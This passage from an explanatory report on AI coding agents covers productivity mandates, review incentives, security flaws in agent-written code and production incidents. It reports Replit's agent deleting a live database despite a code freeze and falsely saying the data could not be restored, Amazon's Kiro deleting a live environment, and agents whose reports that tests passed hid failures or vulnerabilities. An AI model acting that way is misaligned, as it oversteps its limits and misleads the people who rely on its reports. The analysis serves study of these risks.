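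By the summer of 2026, many employers had turned against heavy AI use because of the cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart capping how much their staff could use. A company that caps tokens can still measure output by counting merged pull requests.

### Pressure without time to learn

A mandate can also be self-defeating. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 54 developers at a large software company that strongly promoted AI. The developers were 27 pairs of teammates with similar jobs and seniority, and one person in each pair used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2025, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

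The frequent users tended to treat the tool as a colleague and to keep adjusting their approach when it failed. The infrequent users more often saw it as a feature and gave up quickly. One asked an agent to change 15 files, hit build errors, and went back to doing the job by hand.

Many of the developers said that managers now expected more from them because they had AI, and that tighter deadlines left no time to learn to use it. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox". Under pressure, people return to the methods they know, so they never develop the skill that would save time. One developer got more than ten invitations to AI training in some weeks, from so many sources that it became tempting to skip them all. More specific support helped, such as a colleague demonstrating a common task in the team's own code, or days set aside for learning.

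These accounts come from volunteers at one company and cannot show how common the problem is. They are compatible with the doubling at He and colleagues' company, which took ten months under a CTO who had allowed a year and set no limit on use. The paradox also bears on overtrust, though the interviews did not test this. Someone who has to meet a higher target without time to experiment may avoid the tool, as these developers did, or rely on it without knowing its weaknesses.

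### More code and few more releases

The count of merged pull requests is also a poor measure of how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers without a recorded tool at the time of adoption were probably using AI privately.

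Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (code completion, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own) made 180% more commits. They opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Lines of code grew the most, to about 17 times the earlier level.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. In a standard economic model, with C as the amount of code, H as the human work and equal weights chosen only for illustration, output is

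Y = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by only 21%. If the amount of code became unlimited, output would still rise by only 26%.

A release can contain more changes than it used to, so counting releases may understate what developers delivered. But the researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps without any increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Their data exclude software that companies sell to other businesses or build for themselves, so they do not show what the unnamed company gained, but they are a reason to doubt that twice as many pull requests means twice as much useful software.

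If human review limits output, a company can hire or free up reviewers, or it can make review lighter. Only lighter review raises measured output quickly and with few visible drawbacks.

### Why a target for merged code discourages review

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The token rankings are a simple case, since engineers can use up tokens without anyone else's approval. Merged pull requests are harder to fake, because a colleague or an automatic check usually has to approve them. The weak point is therefore the approval, and reviewing carefully doesn't count towards an engineer's target.

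An engineer who has to go from 21 pull requests a month to 42 might also have 40 a month from colleagues to review. If a proper review takes an hour, a silent approval takes five minutes and each of the engineer's own pull requests takes three hours, approving all 40 silently saves about 37 hours a month. That is enough time for 12 more pull requests, over half of the increase the target requires. A quick approval also helps the colleague's numbers, and the colleague may approve the engineer's pull requests just as quickly in return.

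Under a target for merged pull requests, an engineer loses little by letting a defect through. In the earlier example, a missed defect led to ten hours of later work, most of which could fall on other people. Whoever repairs or reverts the code opens another pull request, which the company counts as extra output even though it is paying to fix a defect.

Nobody has tested how far this explains what happened at the company. There was no similar company without a target to compare it with, and a doubled workload could make review less thorough even if nobody cared about the target. Review comments also became sparser in Bodkin and colleagues' projects, which had no common target as far as anyone knows. The engineers had other reasons to review properly, such as professional pride and having to work with the code later.

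He and colleagues recommend setting goals for review coverage and depth alongside the output goal, and deciding in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review. The second proposal seems safer, because engineers can meet a coverage goal by approving pull requests without comment, and a comment-count goal by leaving trivial remarks.

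## Security flaws in agent-written code

The steady revert rate at the company that doubled its output reflects only the faults that somebody noticed. Users soon complain about a broken button, but a security flaw can sit in working software for years without a complaint because it shows only when someone uses the software in a way its makers did not intend. A developer who relies on an agent's report can therefore let a security flaw through even when the report is accurate.

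### A page that shows anyone's record

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a page where an online shop's customers can see their own details, such as their address and past orders. Each customer's record has a number, and the page's web address ends in that number. The agent writes this code:

```
def show_record(visitor, record_number):
    if not visitor.logged_in:
        return "Please log in"
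    record = database.find(record_number)
    if record is None:
        return "Not found"
    return record
```

It also writes and runs the first three tests in this table.

| Request | What should happen | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alice logs in and asks for record 1042, which is hers | The page shows it | The page shows it |
| Someone who has not logged in asks for record 1042 | The page asks for a login | The page asks for a login |
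| Alice asks for a record that does not exist | "Not found" | "Not found" |
| Ben logs in and asks for record 1042 | "Not found" | The page shows Alice's record |

The agent can now truthfully report: "The customer page works, visitors have to log in, and all tests pass." Only the fourth test, which nobody wrote, would expose the flaw. The code checks that the visitor has an account but never checks that the record belongs to that account. Two more lines above the last one would fix it:

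```
    if record.owner != visitor.id:
        return "Not found"
```

Ben only has to change the number in his browser's address bar. If the shop has 5,000 records numbered in order, a simple program that requests one per second could copy them all in under an hour and a half.

Trying out the page would not reveal this, because the shop's own links take each customer to the right record. A tool like FaithDetector, which compares an agent's claims with its records, would have nothing to flag. If the missing test takes ten minutes and a leak would take 200 hours to deal with, then by the earlier rule the test is worthwhile as long as the chance of a missing ownership check is above 1 in 1,200. The difficulty is thinking of the test everywhere it is needed. An application with 150 pages and four kinds of user has 600 combinations of page and user to consider.

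### Why tests and reviews miss missing checks

Code that passes ordinary tests, which check that software does what people want, can still fail security tests, which check that it refuses what they don't want. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* They collected 186 features from public projects where a person had once written a vulnerable version and someone had later fixed it. They removed each feature, asked agents to write it again from a description that did not mention security, and tested its function and security separately.

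The best of the 12 combinations of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about four in five of the working ones had a security flaw. These figures don't show whether people would do better, because the researchers chose features that people had got wrong the first time. The results also cover only models from 2025.

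Naming the type of weakness in the request made the code more secure, but the share of working solutions fell by about 7 percentage points. Training may be a better remedy. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents whose code worked but was insecure were less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for hidden security risks. After training to improve this planning and testing, the share of working solutions on the same 186-task benchmark rose by 13.6 points. Security also improved, including by 11.5 points on types of weakness the training had not covered.

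A test can also run the dangerous line of code without exposing the danger. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair a program that built an operating-system command from outside text. An attacker could add a second command to that text, and the computer would run it too. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the command as it was. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

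Bai and colleagues found 170 such cases in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, or about 17%. In nearly half, the agent had left out a protection the code needed. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the rate is a poor guide to current agents.

Reviewers have trouble spotting missing checks for a similar reason. In a pull request described in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026), the new code accepted an identifier from the user, and an existing lookup never checked that it belonged to the user's current project. People could reach other projects' data, much as Ben could reach Alice's record. The pull request had not changed the lookup, so the line-by-line comparison would not have highlighted it. A reviewer blocked the pull request because of a different problem with how the page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem could have merged the lookup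 flaw without knowing about it.

The same study compared its own automated reviewer, PRGuard, with the commercial tool CodeRabbit on 12 pull requests. Each blocked ten, but PRGuard identified the real vulnerability in all ten and CodeRabbit in four.

### An early experiment on false confidence

The idea that AI assistants make people overconfident about security comes largely from a Stanford University experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, which participants could question in a separate window, and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and rated the answers to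 the other five.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so others can verify it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the other group wrote code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database instructions into a form and the program carries them out. One participant received working code for signing messages, wrote tests for it and submitted it once the tests passed. The code was insecure, but the tests had checked only whether it worked.

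On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average security rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Within the assistant group, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones.

The evidence is weaker than its reputation. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 43% is six people. When Perry and colleagues pooled all five tasks and adjusted for experience, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

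Other experiments have mostly not found the same harm. In an earlier study, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant made at most 10% more security errors than those without one. Asare and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on 25 people, who wrote more secure code with it on the harder of two tasks and no more or less secure code on the easier one.

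*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers hired 159 freelance developers to build a small website with accounts and passwords, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. They scored the 138 working sites for five protections. The average was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences could be due to chance. About 19% of the sites built with Gemini stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 40% of those built without AI. But around 95% of the sites in every group lacked protection against forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command to the site.

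Newer models may therefore have removed the security penalty that Perry and colleagues saw, at least for people told to pay attention to security, as Jost and colleagues' participants were. Developers don't always ask for secure code, and *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which interviewed and observed 15 professional engineers, found that assistants produced code that worked but was incomplete on security unless the engineers explicitly asked for more. All these user experiments tested tools that help a person write code, so they do not show how confident someone feels about a whole feature that an agent built alone.

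### What a 2026 study found in 4,022 pull requests

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, looked for signs of weak security in 4,022 pull requests, with 16,112 changed files, from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. They chose files where a mistake can expose a whole system to attack, such as the scripts that build and release software. Two language models read the lines each pull request had added and labelled any "security smell", a pattern that suggests a risk without proving one.

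They found at least one smell in 38.9% of the pull requests. Their poster for *Trust but Verify?* gives the count for each category.

| Category | Smells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 7,160 | Fetching an outside component without fixing its exact version |
| Excess privilege | 835 | Running a program with full control of the machine |
| Secrets | 294 | Writing a password or access key into the code |
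| Weak settings | 163 | Leaving debugging switched on |
| Open networks | 153 | Accepting connections from anywhere |
| Unprotected traffic | 96 | Sending data without encryption |

Supply-chain smells made up 82.3% of the total. A project with one of these smells runs whatever its supplier publishes next, which is harmless until someone takes over the supplier's account. Almost all the smells that the models rated critical (99.6%) were secrets. So the 38.9% consists mostly of poor maintenance practices, with a small number of serious problems.

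Sakib and colleagues examined 272 of the flagged secrets and found that 74 (27%) were real. People had added 50 of these to the agents' pull requests, and agents had written the other 24. A developer who checked only the agents' lines would have missed two-thirds of the real secrets.

Reviewers and automated checks did not report 60 of the 74 (81.1%) before integration. All 14 reports came from automated tools. The poster labels the other 60 "silently removed", which suggests that people took at least some of them out without a comment, but it does not give the number that stayed in the main code. Even if a key is removed later, the project's history still contains it, so the owner has to cancel it.

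The language models that did the labelling also made errors. The researchers compared the models' labels with human labels on 376 changes and found a precision of 0.908 and a recall of 0.775, so for every 100 real smells the models would miss about 22 and raise about eight false alarms. The models saw only the added lines, and a line of code rarely shows whether a key still works, which may be why so few of the flagged secrets turned out to be genuine. Because the study left out ordinary application code, it could not have found a flaw like the one in the shop's customer page. It also had no comparison group of pull requests made by people.

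### Whether agents do worse than people

Studies often report high flaw rates in AI-written code, but these rates are hard to interpret without a human baseline. *Broken by Default* (2026) found vulnerabilities in 48% to 62% of the code that seven models wrote for 500 prompts, though its ranking includes no people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) criticizes security benchmarks in general for lacking this comparison.

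Kraishan (2026) made a closer comparison in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, using the same AIDev collection. He searched the lines added in five agents' pull requests, and in people's pull requests from the same period, for eight kinds of dangerous code. He found at least one kind in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Agents wrote passwords or keys into the code less often than people did (0.9% against 2.2%), which fits Sakib and colleagues' finding that people had added most of the real secrets.

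The rate was 1.6% for Cursor and 2.5% for OpenAI Codex, but 9.5% for Claude Code, about twice the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, and larger changes have more room for flaws. This analysis included only 241 Claude Code pull requests, so the 9.5% represents about 23 of them.

The study offers limited reassurance for three reasons. The human pull requests all came from projects where agents also worked, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects, so the two groups are only loosely matched. People chose which jobs to give the agents and may have kept the delicate ones for themselves. Most importantly, a search for dangerous code can't find flaws caused by missing code. In the shop example, the flaw is a missing line, and none of the existing code looks dangerous.

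Baumann and colleagues found a much worse result for agents in SWE-chat. They used Semgrep, a program that scans code for known vulnerabilities, and found that saved changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes people and agents wrote together. Differences in the scanners and the settings may each explain part of the gap between the two studies. Kraishan's pull requests went to established public projects, whose maintainers may be strict, while SWE-chat records individual developers, who may check their agents' work more lightly. Neither study tested this explanation. On present evidence, agents working in projects with some review may write code about as secure as people's, though scanning for visible patterns is a crude measure of security.

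Agents produce more code, so there would be more flaws even at equal flaw rates. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, as at the company with the mandate, the number with a dangerous pattern would nearly double even if the rate fell from 4.6% to 2.9%.

### The Lovable exposure

Lovable builds web applications from a customer's written description. In May 2025, a flaw in its applications entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. Palmer (2025) dates the discovery to 20 March in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*.

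A Lovable application runs mostly in the visitor's browser, which sends requests straight to the database using a key that is visible in the page and meant to be public. Row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each visitor may read or change, protects the data. In many applications those rules were missing or too weak. Palmer's technical description, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), explains that a stranger could then use the key to read personal data and credentials without logging in, and in some projects could also write to the database.

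*Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025), published by Superblocks, which sells a competing product, reports more than 170 exposed applications. Exposure does not prove that anyone stole data. The GCVE vulnerability database (2025) lists a demonstration of the attack, which is weaker than evidence that criminals used it. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

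Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may settle who is liable, but it is a weak argument that customers should have done the checking. The service attracts people who would rather describe an application than program one, and many of them cannot have known that row-level security existed. Owners who collect other people's data do owe them some care, and could have asked someone competent to check the application before launch. But Lovable generated the applications and could have run the same test on all of them, requesting each table with the public key and no login to see whether any private rows came back.

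## Production failures blamed on agents

The exposed Lovable applications did not visibly break, but when a failure destroys data or stops a service, people soon ask whether an AI caused it. The company that has to answer often sells AI itself. People asked whether AI was to blame for incidents at Replit, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026, and the evidence about the cause is much better for some incidents than for others.

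### Replit: a deleted database and a wrong account of the damage

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs an application from a customer's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an application and posting about his progress on X. More than a week in, he reported that the agent had wiped the live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

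The agent's messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots, mixed true and false statements.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had run a database command without permission and destroyed live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data |
| Nobody could restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version | Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked |
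| It had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database | Only the agent's own message supports this |

Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier misreported test results and, despite repeated orders in capital letters not to, filled a database with about 4,000 invented people. These complaints rest on his posts because neither he nor Replit published a full log.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's confession, in which it called its action a catastrophic error of judgement. But the confession was itself an agent's report, given partly in response to leading questions. When asked to rate the severity of its action out of 100, the agent answered 95. Since agents may admit to too much, Masad's confirmation is better evidence of the deletion, and there is no comparable evidence that the agent panicked.

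The claim about the rollback is unusual among false reports because it made the situation look worse than it was. The agent probably did not know what Replit's rollback covered. Masad said afterwards that it had lacked access to the right internal documentation. A tendency to please users by announcing success would not explain the claim. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up recoverable data. Trying the rollback took little time and could have saved everything, so by the earlier rule it was worth doing even if he thought it would probably fail.

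He had also relied on the agent to obey the freeze. A freeze typed into a conversation works only if the agent follows it, and Replit gave the agent access to the live database during development. Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without changing anything. It is therefore fairly well established that the deletion happened because the agent ran the command and Replit's design let the command reach real data.

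### Amazon: leaked accounts and narrow denials

Public information about Amazon's case comes from press reports based on internal sources and from the company's replies. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and customers lost a service for 13 hours.

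Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one region in mainland China. It blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It did not deny that Kiro had made the change.

The two accounts largely agree about what happened but differ over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption. But an engineer typing the commands could have questioned whether deleting a live environment was a sensible fix, so "user error" seems an incomplete description. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which would help whether a person or an agent makes the change. Neither account describes what Kiro told the engineers before or after it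 acted, so it is unclear whether anyone relied on a misleading report or just let the agent run without watching.

In March the Financial Times reported on a briefing note for a meeting of engineers in Amazon's retail business, which had recently had outages, including a failure of its website and app that lasted nearly six hours. The note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault had wide effects, and listed changes made with generative AI as a contributing factor. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

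Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Both accounts may be true. An engineer who follows an agent's bad advice and makes the change by hand has committed a clear commission error, and the resulting change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's denial about AI-written code is therefore compatible with overtrust, and its own account of that one incident is the best evidence of overtrust in any of these cases.

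The broader trend is less certain. The note and the reply may have covered different sets of incidents, and Amazon has not published its reviews of them. Amazon sells Kiro and was encouraging its own developers to use AI, so it has reason to attribute fewer incidents to AI, while staff who dislike being pushed to use the tools have reason to attribute more. The sign-off rule suggests that managers saw a problem, but a cautious manager could have introduced it after a single incident.

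### Microsoft: a July fix that failed in November

On 12 November 2026, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed for users in at least 74 countries. Nickelsburg reports in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI* that online rumours linked the outage to layoffs of experienced staff and to Microsoft's growing use of AI. In its apology the next day, Microsoft called the outage a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (NDTV Profit, *'Recovery Is Underway'*, 2026).

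Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect came from a fix that engineers wrote for these servers and began releasing in July. It was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used, so ordinary Windows computers did not have it. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes the fault as lock contention, in which many tasks stall while waiting for the same shared resource.

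The fix passed load tests, which put a system under heavy traffic, and a gradual release over several weeks. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, so the passing result was accurate for those machines but not for newer ones with more cores, where the contention was worse.

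Three ordinary events then coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's Teams service moved its traffic onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service, and North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft said its systems would normally have coped with all three together.

When a server stopped responding, the system sent its users to the remaining servers, which then hit the same defect. If 80 of 100 servers that share traffic equally stop responding, each of the remaining 20 carries five times its usual load. In the actual outage, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. Safeguards meant to contain a failure within one part of the gateway also failed because of a separate problem, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

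The defect's age slowed the repair. Microsoft's tools for quickly undoing recent changes could not quickly undo one from months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers that came back. Based on the times in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, the active disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

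The cost of finding this defect (L in the earlier rule) grew while it stayed hidden. If the servers had failed in the first days of the July release, Microsoft could probably have withdrawn the fix with its normal tools. A slower release would not have helped much, since three months of real use had exposed nothing. Load tests on the newer machines had a better chance of finding the fault. A company of this size would normally have a second engineer review such a change, but it is unclear how closely anyone read the code.

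### How far to believe Microsoft's denial

Microsoft issued its denial before publishing a settled explanation. The same statement blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity, and two days later a preliminary report named the July fix. The explanation for the missing 14% of capacity also changed, from an unrelated issue the day before in the preliminary report to planned maintenance in the final one. Such revisions are normal after a large failure, but they are a reason to give early statements about causes less weight than later ones.

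The denial, "Not related to AI / agents", was also ambiguous. It could mean that no agent was changing the network that day, or that nobody had used AI to write the July fix. USBE Online's *Digital Fragility in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a commenter who asked, without offering evidence, whether AI had introduced the bug in July. According to El Cronista, Microsoft's later findings ruled out the use of AI tools. That is broader than the first statement, but it still depends on Microsoft's investigation of itself.

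The denial is probably true. No evidence contradicts it, and many engineers worked on the repair, any of whom could embarrass the company by leaking the truth if it were false. Slow, load-dependent faults like this one also occurred long before agents existed. If the denial is true, the outage shows that a defect can survive months of use even when no agent or overconfident report was involved.

AI may still have influenced that month's outages indirectly. Social media users blamed rogue AI for several failures at other organisations over the following days, but Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* relays a Wall Street Journal finding that most of them came from failed upgrades. It also reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier, because AI tools now find flaws much faster. Each fix changes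 working code and can break it. No published account connects the July fix to the increase in security fixes, but a company could truthfully say that people wrote all the code involved in an outage even if AI had increased the risk of it.

In response, Microsoft set a goal of getting urgent security fixes from detection to safe worldwide release within an hour, according to an internal memo described in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, which relays Reuters. An earlier fix had taken five to six days. The company also plans to have AI agents help engineers analyse system health data. In the November outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and still struggled to form a clear picture, so help with diagnosis could be valuable. But engineers would then be relying on the agents' reports in an emergency, when they have the least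 time to check them.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

These incidents became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Lemkin had a large following and posted as things went wrong, someone inside Amazon talked to a newspaper, and Microsoft's failure was too big to hide. An agent that corrupts a small firm's invoices is unlikely to make the news, and reporters can't cover a defect that nobody has noticed. They are also more likely to pursue a story about an agent deleting a database than about a person doing the same.

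One incident is enough to establish that an agent can ignore a code freeze or wrongly declare data lost, though it can't show how often such failures happen. It also gives other companies something specific to check, such as whether their agents can reach live data.

Even if the cause of every outage were known, comparing AI-made changes with others would also require the number of changes that did not fail. Suppose a company merges 2,790 AI-made changes and 310 others in a month and has ten outages, nine of them caused by AI-made changes. A reporter could accurately write that AI caused 90% of the outages, but both kinds of change would have caused about 3.2 outages per thousand.

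Companies that sell a remedy fund much of the survey research on these failures. Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, paid for *The State of AI in Software Engineering* (2025), a survey of 900 engineers and managers. In it, 72% said their organisation had suffered at least one production incident caused by AI-generated code. Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live software, paid for a 2026 survey of 200 technical leaders, which reported that 43% of AI-generated changes needed manual debugging in production after passing earlier tests.

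A paid-for survey can still be accurate, but the respondents may not know which code an agent wrote or what caused an outage, and Amazon's case suggests that people in one company can disagree about both. Harness also asked only about "at least one" incident. If one AI-made change in a thousand caused an incident, an organisation that had merged 1,300 of them would have about a 73% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^1300). The 72% would therefore be unsurprising even if agents' code were very reliable, and a firm that reported none might simply have merged less of it.

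## How unchecked defects add up as agents work longer between checks

The failures at Replit, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft each began with a single change or command. Agents now often make many changes in a row, and a defect in an early change can affect all the later ones. Delegation length is how much work an agent does between one human check and the next.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of delegation for a feature that an agent builds in stages. At the lowest level, the user explains how to fix each failed stage. At the second, the user only points out what is failing, and at the third, the user only says whether the stage passed. At the highest level, the user sends the next request and says nothing about earlier work. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who went further. Peter Steinberger, who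 later joined Codex's maker, OpenAI, described running about a hundred Codex agents at once on one codebase without reading the code or following individual tasks.

### A model of accumulating defects

Suppose that each step of an agent's work adds a defect with probability d, and that checks catch a share c of the defects. The chance that n steps leave no defect is

(1 − d(1 − c))^n

The table uses d = 2%, which is only an illustration.

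| Steps | No checks | Checks catch a fifth | Checks catch four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 85% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 45% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 45% |

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right is more likely than not to have left a defect after 35 steps. A weak check doesn't help much, but one that catches 80% of defects lets the agent take about five times as many steps before an uncaught defect becomes more likely than not.

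In this model, the timing of the checks makes no difference. Five checks spread over 50 steps leave as many defects as one check at the end if they catch the same share. Longer delegation is therefore harmful only if a person catches a smaller share (a lower c) when reviewing 50 steps at once, or if a defect makes later steps more likely to go wrong. The model leaves out both possibilities.

### After the first defect

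An agent may build on an earlier defect, copy the faulty code elsewhere, or repair it. Suppose the risk of adding a defect is 2% per step until the first one and 8% per step afterward. The chance of completing 50 steps with no defects is still 36%, the same as if the risk stayed at 2%. But the agent would make about 2.1 defects on average instead of 1. A thorough check every ten steps that removed every defect would lower that average to about 1.3, because the risk would return to 2% after each check.

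Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, measured how strongly an early error affects later work. They took 73 features from the histories of 53 public projects and divided each into two to ten stages, 3.6 on average. For example, the first stage of one feature adds a command that starts a job, and later stages add a command that waits for the job to finish and support for files as input. Each of ten agents, including one running a Tencent model, built each feature in a single session, extending its own code from stage to stage. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agents never saw the results.

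The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed only 28.5% of the features. Even the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Tests of new behaviour passed 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 22.6% of the time when it had failed. The gap remained, at 72.6% against 29.0%, when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. This comparison controls for feature difficulty, which would produce a gap even if errors never spread, because hard features cause failures at every stage.

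The independent model fits these results fairly well up to the first error. When all earlier stages had passed, agents passed the next one 67% to 78% of the time, with no downward trend. Selection may explain some of that steadiness, since stronger agents and easier features are more likely to reach later stages without errors. Multiplying the first-stage rate by the average rate for later stages (62.7% × 70.1%) predicts that agents would complete 44% of two-stage features, and they completed 44.4%. For five stages the same calculation predicts 15%, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more. Some of those had up to ten stages, and long features may also be harder from the start.

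Errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the later-stage failures. Three language models labelled the causes of failure, and one researcher checked a sample by hand. Agents rarely broke behaviour that already worked.

Agents also failed to notice their own earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so finding errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than fixing them. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with a complete working feature.

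An agent's report that its tests passed was especially misleading after an error. When an agent's final test run passed, the stage still failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time if the previous stage had passed, and 75.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed.

No user gave feedback in any of these runs, so the study cannot show how much a check between stages would have helped.

### Broken behaviour or bad code

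Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing such checks in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents do the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the code the project's developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from the agent's own code. The developers' code stands in for a perfect check after each step, in which somebody replaces the agent's work with a correct version.

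Across five coding systems and two language models, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. When the earlier work also had to keep working, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because on the first task, where both versions started from the same code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the other direction.

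In one project, an agent's first change used faulty logic to split text into lines and failed the hidden tests. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' version of the code, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

In about two-thirds of the cases (1,349 of 1,996), the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task. Agents that started from this code passed every test only 1.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% when they did the same tasks from the developers' code. Part of that gap exists because an old failure counts against the new task until somebody fixes it. But the agents also solved the new task, judged on its own, 7.6 percentage points less often. A developer would probably notice the 28% of these failures in which the agent produced no valid change. In 38%, the code ran but did the wrong thing.

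In the other 647 cases, the agents' code passed all the earlier tests, and the disadvantage disappeared, with agents succeeding 56.6% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers'. Pan and colleagues also found that code complexity and the size of the earlier change did not predict when an agent would do worse starting from its own code. They conclude that agent-written code makes later changes harder mainly because of broken behaviour, and that agents should make sure all earlier tests still pass before they call a change complete.

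This is the best evidence that agent-written code is not inherently harder to maintain, but it covers short sequences. The typical change in the original projects was 17 lines, and only two agent changes came before the last task. Human maintainers may also struggle with code that the next agent handles easily.

### Code that gets harder to follow

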